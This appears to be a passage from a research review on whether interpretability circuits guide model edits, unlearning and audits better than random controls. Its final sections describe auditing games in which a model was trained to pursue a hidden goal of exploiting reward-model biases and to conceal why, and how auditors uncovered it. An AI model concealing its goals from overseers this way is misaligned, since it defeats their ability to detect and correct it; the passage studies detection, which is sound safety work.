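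These edits are less local than they sound, because only b is restricted to the chosen heads, while a can still respond to every head in the layer. The strength of a single-head edit can therefore depend on information from other heads. This makes it less surprising that editing one head is enough, but it also reinforces the conclusion, because a behaviour can be controlled through a head that does not contain the relevant information.

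### What a successful edit still shows

Wang and Veitch found that the edit worked just as well at locations that nobody had linked to truthfulness. This one clear counterexample is enough to show that changing a behavior by editing part of a model does not, on its own, establish that the model computes the behavior there.

Wang and Veitch did not rule out every claim about location. The selected heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which test how probable the model finds each of a fixed set of answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more to what the model "knows" than to what it writes, but caution that this is not rigorous evidence either. They also studied heads chosen by probes, rather than a circuit with specified connections, and tested only one model and one broad behaviour. A precise circuit for a narrow task might do better.

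A successful edit shows that someone can control the behaviour from that location. This may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't mean that someone could monitor truthfulness by watching the edited heads, because a change in an unrelated head could alter the answers without acting through the edited ones.

One reply is that Wang and Veitch gave their edits too much freedom. Training can build a new way of producing truthful answers at almost any convenient location, but it has less room to do this if the circuit determines what to change and how. Another reply is that a good circuit should predict an edit's side effects as well as its main effect. A third is that researchers can repeat the edit at matched random locations, which directly tests the missing premise. All three replies are sound, but recent experiments show that each has limits.

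### Removing a cue without training the edit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) came closest to an edit determined by a circuit. They built circuits from features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often describe what one of these features responds to, which is much harder to do for a typical neuron.

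The SHIFT method removes a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue. Its demonstration used a classifier trained on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

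Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions on the training data. They inspected each feature and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They used no labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
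| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. Concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, classifies each biography using only its similarity to a list of chosen concepts.

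SHIFT nearly eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender. It also matched the profession accuracy that Marks and colleagues got by choosing 55 features using gender labels from the balanced data. Retraining on the original biased data, with the features still removed, improved the classifier further.

This is better evidence than a trained edit because the researchers chose the features by their apparent meaning, and the edit could only remove them. The researchers could not keep adjusting the edit until gender no longer had an effect, so its success supports their interpretation of the features.

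SHIFT's success gives less support to the circuit as a whole, because SHIFT uses the list of features but ignores the connections between them. The result would be the same if every edge were wrong. The comparisons also lack a random control. Marks and colleagues could have removed 55 of the 67 features at random, many times over, to check how much their judgements about which features to remove contributed. The neuron comparison is not a substitute because it changes the kind of unit as well as the method of selection.

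*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later reran SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and reported that this removed the gender cue more effectively. That suggests feature quality matters, but it doesn't test the connections either.

### Comparing circuits with random selections

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce a software library called CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* and show why random controls matter. They used circuits to decide which parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove, compress or retrain, and the task was answering yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The runs come from their larger audit, *Faithfulness Is Not Actionability*, which examines whether a circuit's faithfulness predicts how useful it is for interventions.

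In the fine-tuning experiment, researchers compared training only the 30% of the model that a circuit ranked as most important with training a random 30% and training the full model, all on the same 500 examples. With the circuit found by IBCircuit, a method that learns which components to keep, accuracy was 69.7%, modestly higher than the 66.7% for a random selection and 67.7% for the full model. But across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the average difference between the guided and random selections was practically zero (−0.001).

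Freezing 70% of the model during training also helped preserve its general use of language, whether the part to train was chosen using a circuit or at random. Perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it, so lower is better) was 11.05 before training. It rose to 14.2–22.0 after training the full model, but only to 12.0–14.1 with circuit-guided training and 11.7–13.9 with random selections. Without the random control, researchers might have concluded that the circuit kept the edit away from unrelated abilities.

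For pruning, the choice of components mattered much more. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP layers. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy when they used IBCircuit's ranking to choose what to remove, 57.1% with EAP-IG's and 51.9% with a random one. A standard gradient-based method that doesn't use circuits did better than all three, reaching 102.7% of the original accuracy.

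Among ten methods for ranking components, those that scored higher on faithfulness under activation patching tended to leave the model less accurate after pruning (ρ = −0.78, where −1 would mean that the two measures ranked the methods in exactly opposite order). Faithfulness on the discovery task was therefore a misleading guide to which components could be removed safely.

The result was different for quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Seth and colleagues used each ranking to choose which components to keep at higher precision. The accuracy that remained after quantisation correlated with faithfulness under ablation (ρ = 0.73, p = 0.031), but not significantly with faithfulness under patching (ρ = 0.23, p = 0.55). They suggest that quantisation errors are more like ablation than patching.

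These correlations cover only nine or ten ranking methods, and each intervention used one random seed. The negative correlation for pruning comes from one model on one task, and in the larger audit the correlation changed sign between tasks. The safest conclusion is that researchers have to test each use of a circuit directly and compare the results with those from random selections.

A successful edit can show that a circuit is one way to control a behaviour without showing that it is the only way, even if the same edit fails on randomly chosen components. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that intervening on selected neurons made models refuse requests about hate and crime, while intervening on random neurons from the same layers did not. The choice of neurons therefore mattered, but two selection methods both succeeded even though their top choices shared only a small fraction of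 neurons. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines a strong form of non-identifiability, in which two circuits with little overlap each preserve the model's performance to within a small tolerance.

### Damage to other tasks

A circuit can also beat random components because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) tested for this in five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions. For each task, they found the most important components on each of 1,000 prompts and defined the circuit as the components that recurred on at least half the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on new prompts.

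For each task, the study calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy lost by ablating that task's circuit minus the average accuracy lost by ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. Suppose accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when the addition circuit is ablated and by an average of 55 points when one of the other circuits is ablated. The gap is 5 points, so most of the loss is not specific to ablating the addition circuit.

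| Units in the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

RelP (relevance patching) is a variant of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with another backward signal. With either method, circuits made of whole components were barely specific to their tasks. Yet on most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, so that comparison alone would have made these circuits look successful.

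This is because the circuits were largely the same. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the discovery method affected the circuit more than the task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Ablating one of these layers may reduce accuracy on addition, but that wouldn't show that the layer does addition.

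Addition was also the only task whose circuit had a part clearly specific to that task. When Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs, the components found only in the addition circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the components unique to a circuit reduced accuracy elsewhere at least as much as on the circuit's own task, or nearly as much.

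Circuits made of neurons were more specific but less consistent. Only about 4% of the neurons that EAP-IG selected for a typical prompt belonged to the task's shared circuit. For IOI, ablating that shared circuit did not reduce accuracy. Using smaller units can therefore make an edit more precise, but the units chosen for one prompt may not matter on another.

Li and Subramani ablated whole nodes and did not test particular edges. Two tasks could use the same MLP layer through different connections, and editing those connections might be more selective. Their results are therefore strongest as evidence against edits that change entire components.

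### Training a few layers or all of them

Even a well-supported location may be a poor place for an edit. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found this in *Human Interventions as Labels*, a study of AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. In their test environment, an agent receives a short instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. It should act if only one item fits and ask if the instruction is ambiguous. The researchers selected five models that often asked when the answer was already clear.

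The researchers first trained a probe to predict whether a model was about to ask a question. They then shifted the model's activation at one layer along the probe's direction, past its typical value when the model acted. On held-out prompts, this turned 72–100% of unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. They had chosen the layer and the size of the shift using separate training data.

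Random directions changed none of the decisions at the chosen layers, but this control was weaker than it sounds. Zavattari and colleagues ran it only with a milder version of the edit, which flipped just 12–20% of decisions in four of the models even along the learned direction. The random directions also moved the activations less than the learned direction did. A tougher comparison in gemma-2-2b used a direction based on instructions to always ask or never ask. Under the same mild edit, that direction flipped all 76 decisions, while the learned direction flipped 9.

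They then tried to make the correction permanent. They trained two versions of each model with the same data and settings, one with changes only in a band of layers around the causal location and the other with changes in all layers. To pass, an edited model had to cut both the number of interventions by a simulated supervisor and the supervisor's overall workload by at least half. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

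| Model | Causal layers only: runs passed | All layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localised training passed in 4 of 13 runs, and full training passed in 9. Localised training was clearly better on Qwen, because training all layers made the model drop too many useful questions. On Gemma, localised training taught the model never to ask questions.

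A failed edit of this kind doesn't refute the claim that the location is causal. When Zavattari and colleagues widened the band of edited layers in Gemma, the model couldn't learn the corrections with three layers. With 8–12 layers, it learned the rule "never ask", and it needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn when asking was still appropriate. The location could affect the decision but had too little capacity for a more complicated rule.

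The successful edit to Qwen doesn't confirm the location either, because it was compared with training all layers rather than an equally wide band elsewhere. Training fewer parameters may have preserved performance on the useful questions wherever those parameters were, just as random selections preserved general language use in CircuitKIT's experiment.

Zavattari and colleagues also tried to predict which models would benefit from localised training. Their first rule, based on how closely the direction for asking aligned with the direction for following instructions about asking, fitted Qwen and gemma but failed on OLMo-3. They added a second rule based on the depth of the causal layer, and both rules failed on Phi-4. They had written down their predictions before seeing the outcomes and had agreed on when to stop, so they reported the failures instead of fitting a third rule. Only the team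 recorded these commitments, but doing so still made it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards.

### An edit test that would count as evidence

An edit test that could support a circuit would have these parts:

1. Before editing, the researchers write down which components and connections they will change, how they will change them, and what the model should then output. They also predict at least one side effect that a competing explanation would not.
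2. The circuit determines the edit. If any part of it needs training, every control location gets the same data, objective and effort to find good settings.
3. The researchers repeat the edit at many random locations, matched for the number and type of components, their layers and the size of the change in activations. They also try the circuits for other tasks and, if there is one, a competing circuit for the same task.
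4. They use new prompts to measure the intended change, the predicted side effects, performance on related and unrelated tasks, and general ability. If the aim is to remove knowledge, they add a relearning test.
5. They repeat the whole procedure, including circuit discovery, and report every run.

Researchers can calculate a p-value from the random locations with the same formula as for randomised networks. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, 5 of 24 random heads matched the effect of training all the heads. A head singled out by a circuit that did equally well would have p = (1 + 5) / (24 + 1) = 0.24, which is weak evidence that the head is special. The other controls help to interpret a success:

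| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Random locations work as well | The edit gives no support to the claimed location |
| The circuit beats random locations but not other tasks' circuits | The edit affects components that many tasks need |
| A competing circuit works as well | The behaviour can be controlled from more than one place |
| The circuit beats every control, but a predicted side effect is missing | The location matters, but the explanation of what it does is wrong or incomplete |
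| The circuit beats every control and the side effects match | The location and the explanation both gain support |

IOI is a good candidate for this test because the claim about its circuit is precise. If the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name, then an interchange intervention that copies their activations from a prompt where the name in the other position is repeated should make the model switch to the other name. Copying activations at random heads in the same layers should not have this effect, and the edit to the S-inhibition heads should not change how the model completes year ranges. Copying needs no training, so the random heads would not be at a disadvantage, and a failed edit would count against the circuit's explanation because poor training could not be the cause.

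## Does aiming at the mechanism make unlearning last?

Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as someone's phone number or instructions for a cyberattack, without training a new model on cleaned data. Researchers put prompts about this knowledge in a forget set, and prompts that the model should go on answering as before in a retain set. They then usually train the model to minimise a loss of the form

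L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The first term falls as the model stops giving its old answers on the forget set. The second stays low if the model still does well on the retain set. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A model can score poorly on the forget set and still have the knowledge. To name an athlete's sport, a model has to retrieve the sport and then turn it into an answer. If unlearning disrupts only the second step, the model still represents the sport internally, and a different prompt or a little more training may bring it out. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore argued for examining a model's parameters as well as its behaviour. They identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them.

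This makes unlearning a more demanding test of localisation than most edits. Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful by editing randomly chosen heads, but an edit that removes knowledge should also hold up when researchers reword the prompt, change the answer format or probe for the fact. The hardest check is usually a relearning test, in which researchers retrain the model on part of the forget set and measure whether the rest returns. One athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so if the model's accuracy on the athletes left out of retraining rises well above chance, it must have kept some of the knowledge.

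### Editing where the model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used these checks in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to compare two ways of choosing which components to edit. The first, output tracing, picks the components with the largest effect on the model's answer, and they did this with both causal tracing and attribution patching. The second picks the MLP layers that look up the fact, which add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete. Later components then extract the sport and write it to the output.

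To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at every layer to predict the athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose steeply over layers 2–7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2–8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they selected the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact, a dataset of miscellaneous facts, has too many different answers for a probe, so they worked backwards from the answer using path patching, which replaces the signal along a single route through the model. They first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLPs that affect it through those components.

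The main experiment used a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. Guo and colleagues chose 16 athletes for one forget set and 64 for another, and trained each model to assign these athletes a wrong sport while preserving its other knowledge. They updated only the selected components. The output-based, lookup and random selections had the same number of parameters. As further baselines, they trained all the MLPs or the whole model.

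On prompts worded like the training prompts, every selection worked about equally well. Only the lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful degree. Models edited this way gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any of the others.

Guo and colleagues tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 63% is good evidence that the knowledge had survived. The 20% is below the guessing rate, which suggests that the lookup-edited models were still giving many of the false answers they had learned. The lookup edits therefore lasted, but this doesn't prove that they had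 removed the true answers.

Probing gave similar results. After output-based edits, probes could still predict the true sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy, and they were least accurate after lookup edits. This test somewhat favours the lookup edits, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose which layers to edit.

### How much better than no localisation?

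In another experiment, Guo and colleagues made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player, without teaching them a replacement. They used MMLU to check general ability. The table gives accuracy after unlearning, and lower is better in the first two columns.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
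| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Unlearning with attribution patching seems to have worked perfectly when tested in the original format, but the model still picks the right sport on 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model reduces this to 19.6%, so localising by output was far worse than not localising at all. Lookup's advantage over training the whole model is much smaller, at 8.6 points.

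The random selection failed to remove the facts even in the original format, so its multiple-choice score is weak evidence about robustness. It used the training settings that Guo and colleagues had tuned for causal tracing, which may not have suited it. A model could also do well on the task by never answering "basketball", because every athlete in the forget set plays that sport. The sets of 16 and 64 athletes avoid this problem because they include all three sports.

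The relearning result needs a similar qualification, because Guo and colleagues describe the whole-model, all-MLP and random baselines in their appendix as "competitive" with the lookup edits on this test. The contrast between 63% and 20% is therefore mainly evidence against output-based localisation, and only weak evidence that finding the lookup layers is necessary.

Relearning was uninformative on their other tasks. When the forget set contained every player of one sport, all the edited models regained 100% accuracy, because the players all have the same answer and relearning it for the first half reveals it for the second. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%, whichever components were edited.

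### What this means for circuit discovery

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all choose edges by their effect on the output, and the faithfulness score also measures output. Guo and colleagues class ACDC and EAP as output tracing, although they did not test complete circuits from either. A faithful circuit could well contain both the lookup layers and the components that extract the answer. But a researcher with only the list of components and their scores would not know which to edit, and the highest-scoring components may be the wrong ones. In this study, the useful guide was an account of what each stage does.

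Guo and colleagues think the output-based edits failed because they mostly changed the extraction stage. This explanation fits attribution patching well. For 16 CounterFact facts, that method selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and only 9% in the lookup MLPs. The explanation fits causal tracing less well, since that method selected 30% of the extraction MLPs' parameters and 36% of the lookup MLPs'. When the researchers trained a mask to switch off about 6 million weights within the causal-tracing selection, it covered nearly equal shares of the extraction MLPs (0.15%) and the lookup MLPs (0.13%).

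Others doubt that localisation helps at all. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the assumption that changing specific parameters removes knowledge effectively, and concluded that it does not hold. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes an experiment of this kind in which changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing the localised ones. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' relearning results, where the random baselines were close to lookup, but harder to reconcile with the large gap they found on multiple-choice questions.

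### Separating what to forget from what to keep

In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) base an unlearning method on circuit discovery. They use Edge Pruning to find one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and work out whether each component needs all of its inputs (an AND gate) or just one (an OR gate). They then write the two circuits as a logical formula that requires the forget circuit to fail and the retain circuit to keep working, and use a standard solver to look for a way to satisfy it.

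Suppose the forget circuit works if either A or B is active, and the retain circuit needs both B and C. Breaking the forget circuit requires disabling both A and B, but the retain circuit needs B. The solver therefore marks A as a component to forget, C as one to retain and B as a conflict. CLUE first trains the forget components using only the forget loss, then trains the conflict components using both losses.

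In one test, Zephyr-7B had to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from the WMDP benchmark while keeping its ability to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 55.5% to 26.7%, compared with 29.2% for WAGLE, the best competing localisation method on this measure. Sentiment accuracy rose from 72.7% to 91.0%, compared with 77.1% for WAGLE.

The increase in sentiment accuracy is a sign that the method trained the model on the retained task as well as protecting it. Average accuracy on a set of unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, almost as low as with WAGLE (38.4%). CLUE also changed 58% of the model's parameters, so the edit was only loosely local.

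Chen and colleagues report that denser circuits were both more faithful and better for forgetting. The better forgetting could come from the greater faithfulness, as circuit researchers would hope, or from the greater density, which lets training change more of the model. They did not compare each circuit with random selections of the same size, which would have separated the two effects.

CLUE also includes no relearning test. Such a test matters especially here because CLUE's default forget loss trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know", and a model can learn to refuse while keeping the knowledge. CLUE's results support its method of balancing two objectives, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone or that the circuits were needed to suppress it.

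### Predicting which facts will be hard to remove

Circuits might also help predict which facts will resist unlearning. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, first ran an optimisation to find examples that were consistently easy or hard to unlearn. They found a reference circuit for each group in the original model, then compared every other example's circuit with the two references. If s_E is its similarity to the easy circuit and s_H its similarity to the hard one, the difficulty score is

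CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

An example with similarities of 0.6 to the easy circuit and 0.2 to the hard one would score 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn.

The score was tested on TOFU, a dataset of facts about invented authors. Unlearning efficacy, which measures how little the model's output overlaps with the original answer, averaged 57.8 over four unlearning methods on the standard forget set. It was 43.7 on examples the score picked as hard and 61.1 on those it picked as easy. The score therefore helped predict difficulty, though it was much better at finding hard examples than easy ones. Easy examples tended to use shorter routes through earlier layers, while hard ones depended more on deeper routes near the output.

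This uses circuits in the unedited model to predict how hard an example will be to unlearn, which is more interesting than using them to compute another faithfulness score. However, the reference circuits come from examples whose difficulty Cheng and colleagues had already measured by unlearning them. A new example might score as hard because it resembles the hard examples in some simpler way that also affects its circuit. They found no common topic in the words that distinguished the groups, so a shared topic is a less likely explanation. Their metrics also did not include relearning, so the examples they classed as easy to unlearn may only be easy to suppress.

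### Circuits that shift during training

Unlearning may change the circuit that guided it. In CLUE's test with cybersecurity and sentiment, the share of conflict components fell from 44% before unlearning to 28% afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), largely the same team as CLUE's, tracked circuits throughout fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their measure of change, circuit distance, adds up how much each edge's effect on the output has changed since training began.

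Circuits shifted on every task, even when the researchers trained only on examples the model already got right. Attention components usually shifted more than MLPs. In Mistral, the circuit distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs on a task of continuing repeated text, and 1.20 and 0.41 on factual questions. Some of the shift may be noise from rerunning circuit discovery, because circuits found on different samples of the same data also disagreed.

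A shift in the circuit matters because the usual procedure freezes everything outside the original circuit, including components the model might have come to rely on. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by training 800 components chosen from a circuit, 800 random ones with the same ratio of attention to MLP components, or the whole model. Training the circuit components worked better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training the random ones. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for the circuits and between 72% and 75% for the random selections.

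They also compared the three approaches on unlearning. In the table, forgetting is 100% minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and the retained task is a set of science questions.

| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on retained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
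| Continuing repeated text | Whole model | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

On repeated text, the random selection improves on the whole model by nearly as much as the circuit does. On biology, the circuit beats the random selection by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on the retained task. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger difference to MLPs, which dominate factual tasks and change less during training, so the original circuit remains a better guide. This is plausible and would also help explain why editing lookup MLPs worked for Guo and colleagues. But the evidence is a gap of about two points on one factual task, with no relearning test.

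A further experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the original location was out of date rather than irrelevant. They trained the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the trained version, and used it to choose which components of the original model to train. This did substantially better on both arithmetic and the retained task. A circuit can therefore fail as a guide to training even if it correctly describes the model before training. The method isn't practical, because it requires completing the training first.

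### Unlearning when the location is known

All of these studies have to guess where the knowledge is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LACUNA* by training the knowledge into known weights. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

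This let them check whether an unlearning method had changed the right weights. They measured this with AUC-ROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of targeted change than one from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely above chance. SimNPO trains the whole model against the forget set. The model then reproduced only 17.7% of the tokens in the forgotten addresses, so SimNPO had suppressed most of the information without concentrating its changes where the information was stored.

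Boglioni and colleagues also built an "oracle", a simple method for which they specified the weights to change. It scored 0.915 for location and left 1.6% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on other people's details and prompted it for the forgotten details up to 200 times per person. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO's leaked more, and those edited with the localisation methods AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

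This is the most direct evidence that targeting the right weights makes unlearning last. However, the oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, which may have contributed to its advantage. The researchers did not test that objective on an equal number of random weights. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as the oracle did, so a method can resist relearning without precise localisation.

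It would also be hard for any circuit to do well on LACUNA, because the designated weights are scattered through almost every layer, whereas a circuit consists of whole heads, MLPs or neurons. AlphaEdit changes MLPs in early and middle layers, roughly where Guo and colleagues found fact lookup, but the new information in these models was not concentrated there. LACUNA therefore neither replicates nor refutes their result. Repeating their comparison on a newer model would require components selected for fact lookup, an output-based circuit and random MLPs of equal size, all with the same training objective and relearning test.

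Changing the training method can also make unlearning more resistant to relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that directing unlearning at less prominent components of a model's representations reduced how much knowledge returned after retraining. The method did not depend on finding a circuit, and the improvement held on three datasets, including one on hazardous biology and one on hazardous cybersecurity.

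## Does knowledge of internal mechanisms help an audit find hidden behaviour?

Unlike someone who edits a model or makes it unlearn a fact, an auditor doesn't know in advance which behaviour to look for, and has to work out whether the model does anything its developers would object to. Researchers test audits with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a concealed behaviour and a second team, which knows nothing about that training, tries to find the behaviour with a given set of tools. The first team knows the right answer, so it can score the second team's report, which nobody can do reliably for an ordinary model.

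### What success in an auditing game shows

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. The goal was to earn high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the variant on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal its reason for doing so.

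*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that success depended crucially on access to the target model's training data. An auditor who can search that data may simply come across the invented Oxford study.

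An interpretability tool can reveal the same information less directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier audits in which AI agents used sparse autoencoders. The agents could succeed only if the autoencoder's training data included the Oxford documents, so the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

A win in an auditing game is therefore evidence for the whole workflow, including the auditors, their tools and the data they can see. To credit a particular circuit, researchers would have to repeat the audit without the circuit, and again with a false circuit of similar size and plausibility. Suppose agents find the behaviour in 12 of 16 audits with the true circuit, 6 of 16 with no circuit and 12 of 16 with the false one. The benefit then didn't come from the circuit being right. Perhaps any diagram would have led the agents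 to try more varied questions.

Comparing the true circuit only with a false one isn't enough, because the false circuit might mislead the auditors. If they succeed in 6 audits with the true circuit, 6 with no circuit and 2 with the false one, they do better with the true circuit than with the false one, but no better than with no circuit. The closest experiments so far have given auditors whole tools or withheld them, but haven't substituted a false circuit.

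### Tracing a goal that the researchers already knew

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in the model from the human game. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to replace the model's MLP neurons with more interpretable features. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of how those features affect each other and the output.

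One feature represented the reward-model biases from the Oxford study. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a chat with an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. That prompt asked for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five related features showed the same contrast to varying degrees. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model had made the biases part of its assistant character, and that cues in the conversation determined when it acted on them.

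They tested this by suppressing the features during several biased responses:

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after listing law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after listing law schools | Yes | 56% | 0% |
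| Naming the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

A circuit can add to what an auditor learns from observing behaviour. In the soup example, the graph contained a weak route to "chocolate" through the reward-model features and stronger routes from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. The model seems to have learned both a general goal and a separate habit of mentioning chocolate. An auditor who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the goal or the habit had caused it.

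However, the audit wasn't blind, because Lindsey and colleagues knew the hidden goal and their transcoder's training data included the Oxford documents. They also chose cases where the method worked, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Suppressing the same number of unrelated features, of equal strength, would help show how much of the change was specific to the claimed circuit. When Anthropic researchers later replicated the target model and found a relevant feature, they were unsure whether it would have helped an audit team, because they hadn't run an auditing game.

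### Repeating the audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran audits using AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their main tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The researchers train the pair to reconstruct activations accurately, so the description has to preserve information about the activation.

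The auditing agents had different combinations of NLAs, sparse autoencoders and training-data search. An audit succeeded if the report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented reward-model biases. Agents with an NLA could succeed without any training data, and they did better than agents without one when both could search all the data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either case.

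NLAs gave no benefit when the agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a behaviour, such as recommending chocolate, to its cause.

This comparison is good evidence that the NLA helped, but it shows less clearly how. Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the target, so they inherited what the target knew about the Oxford study. Some of the NLA's descriptions might have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. An auditor might not care about the difference, but it matters to anyone who treats the description as an account of the target's mechanism. Running the NLA on activations from a model without the hidden goal would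 help to separate these two sources.

The audit also benefited from earlier work on the circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found a reward-model feature. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but didn't connect them to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use, so the result may overstate how well the tool would do in a first audit.

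### What helps across many hidden behaviours

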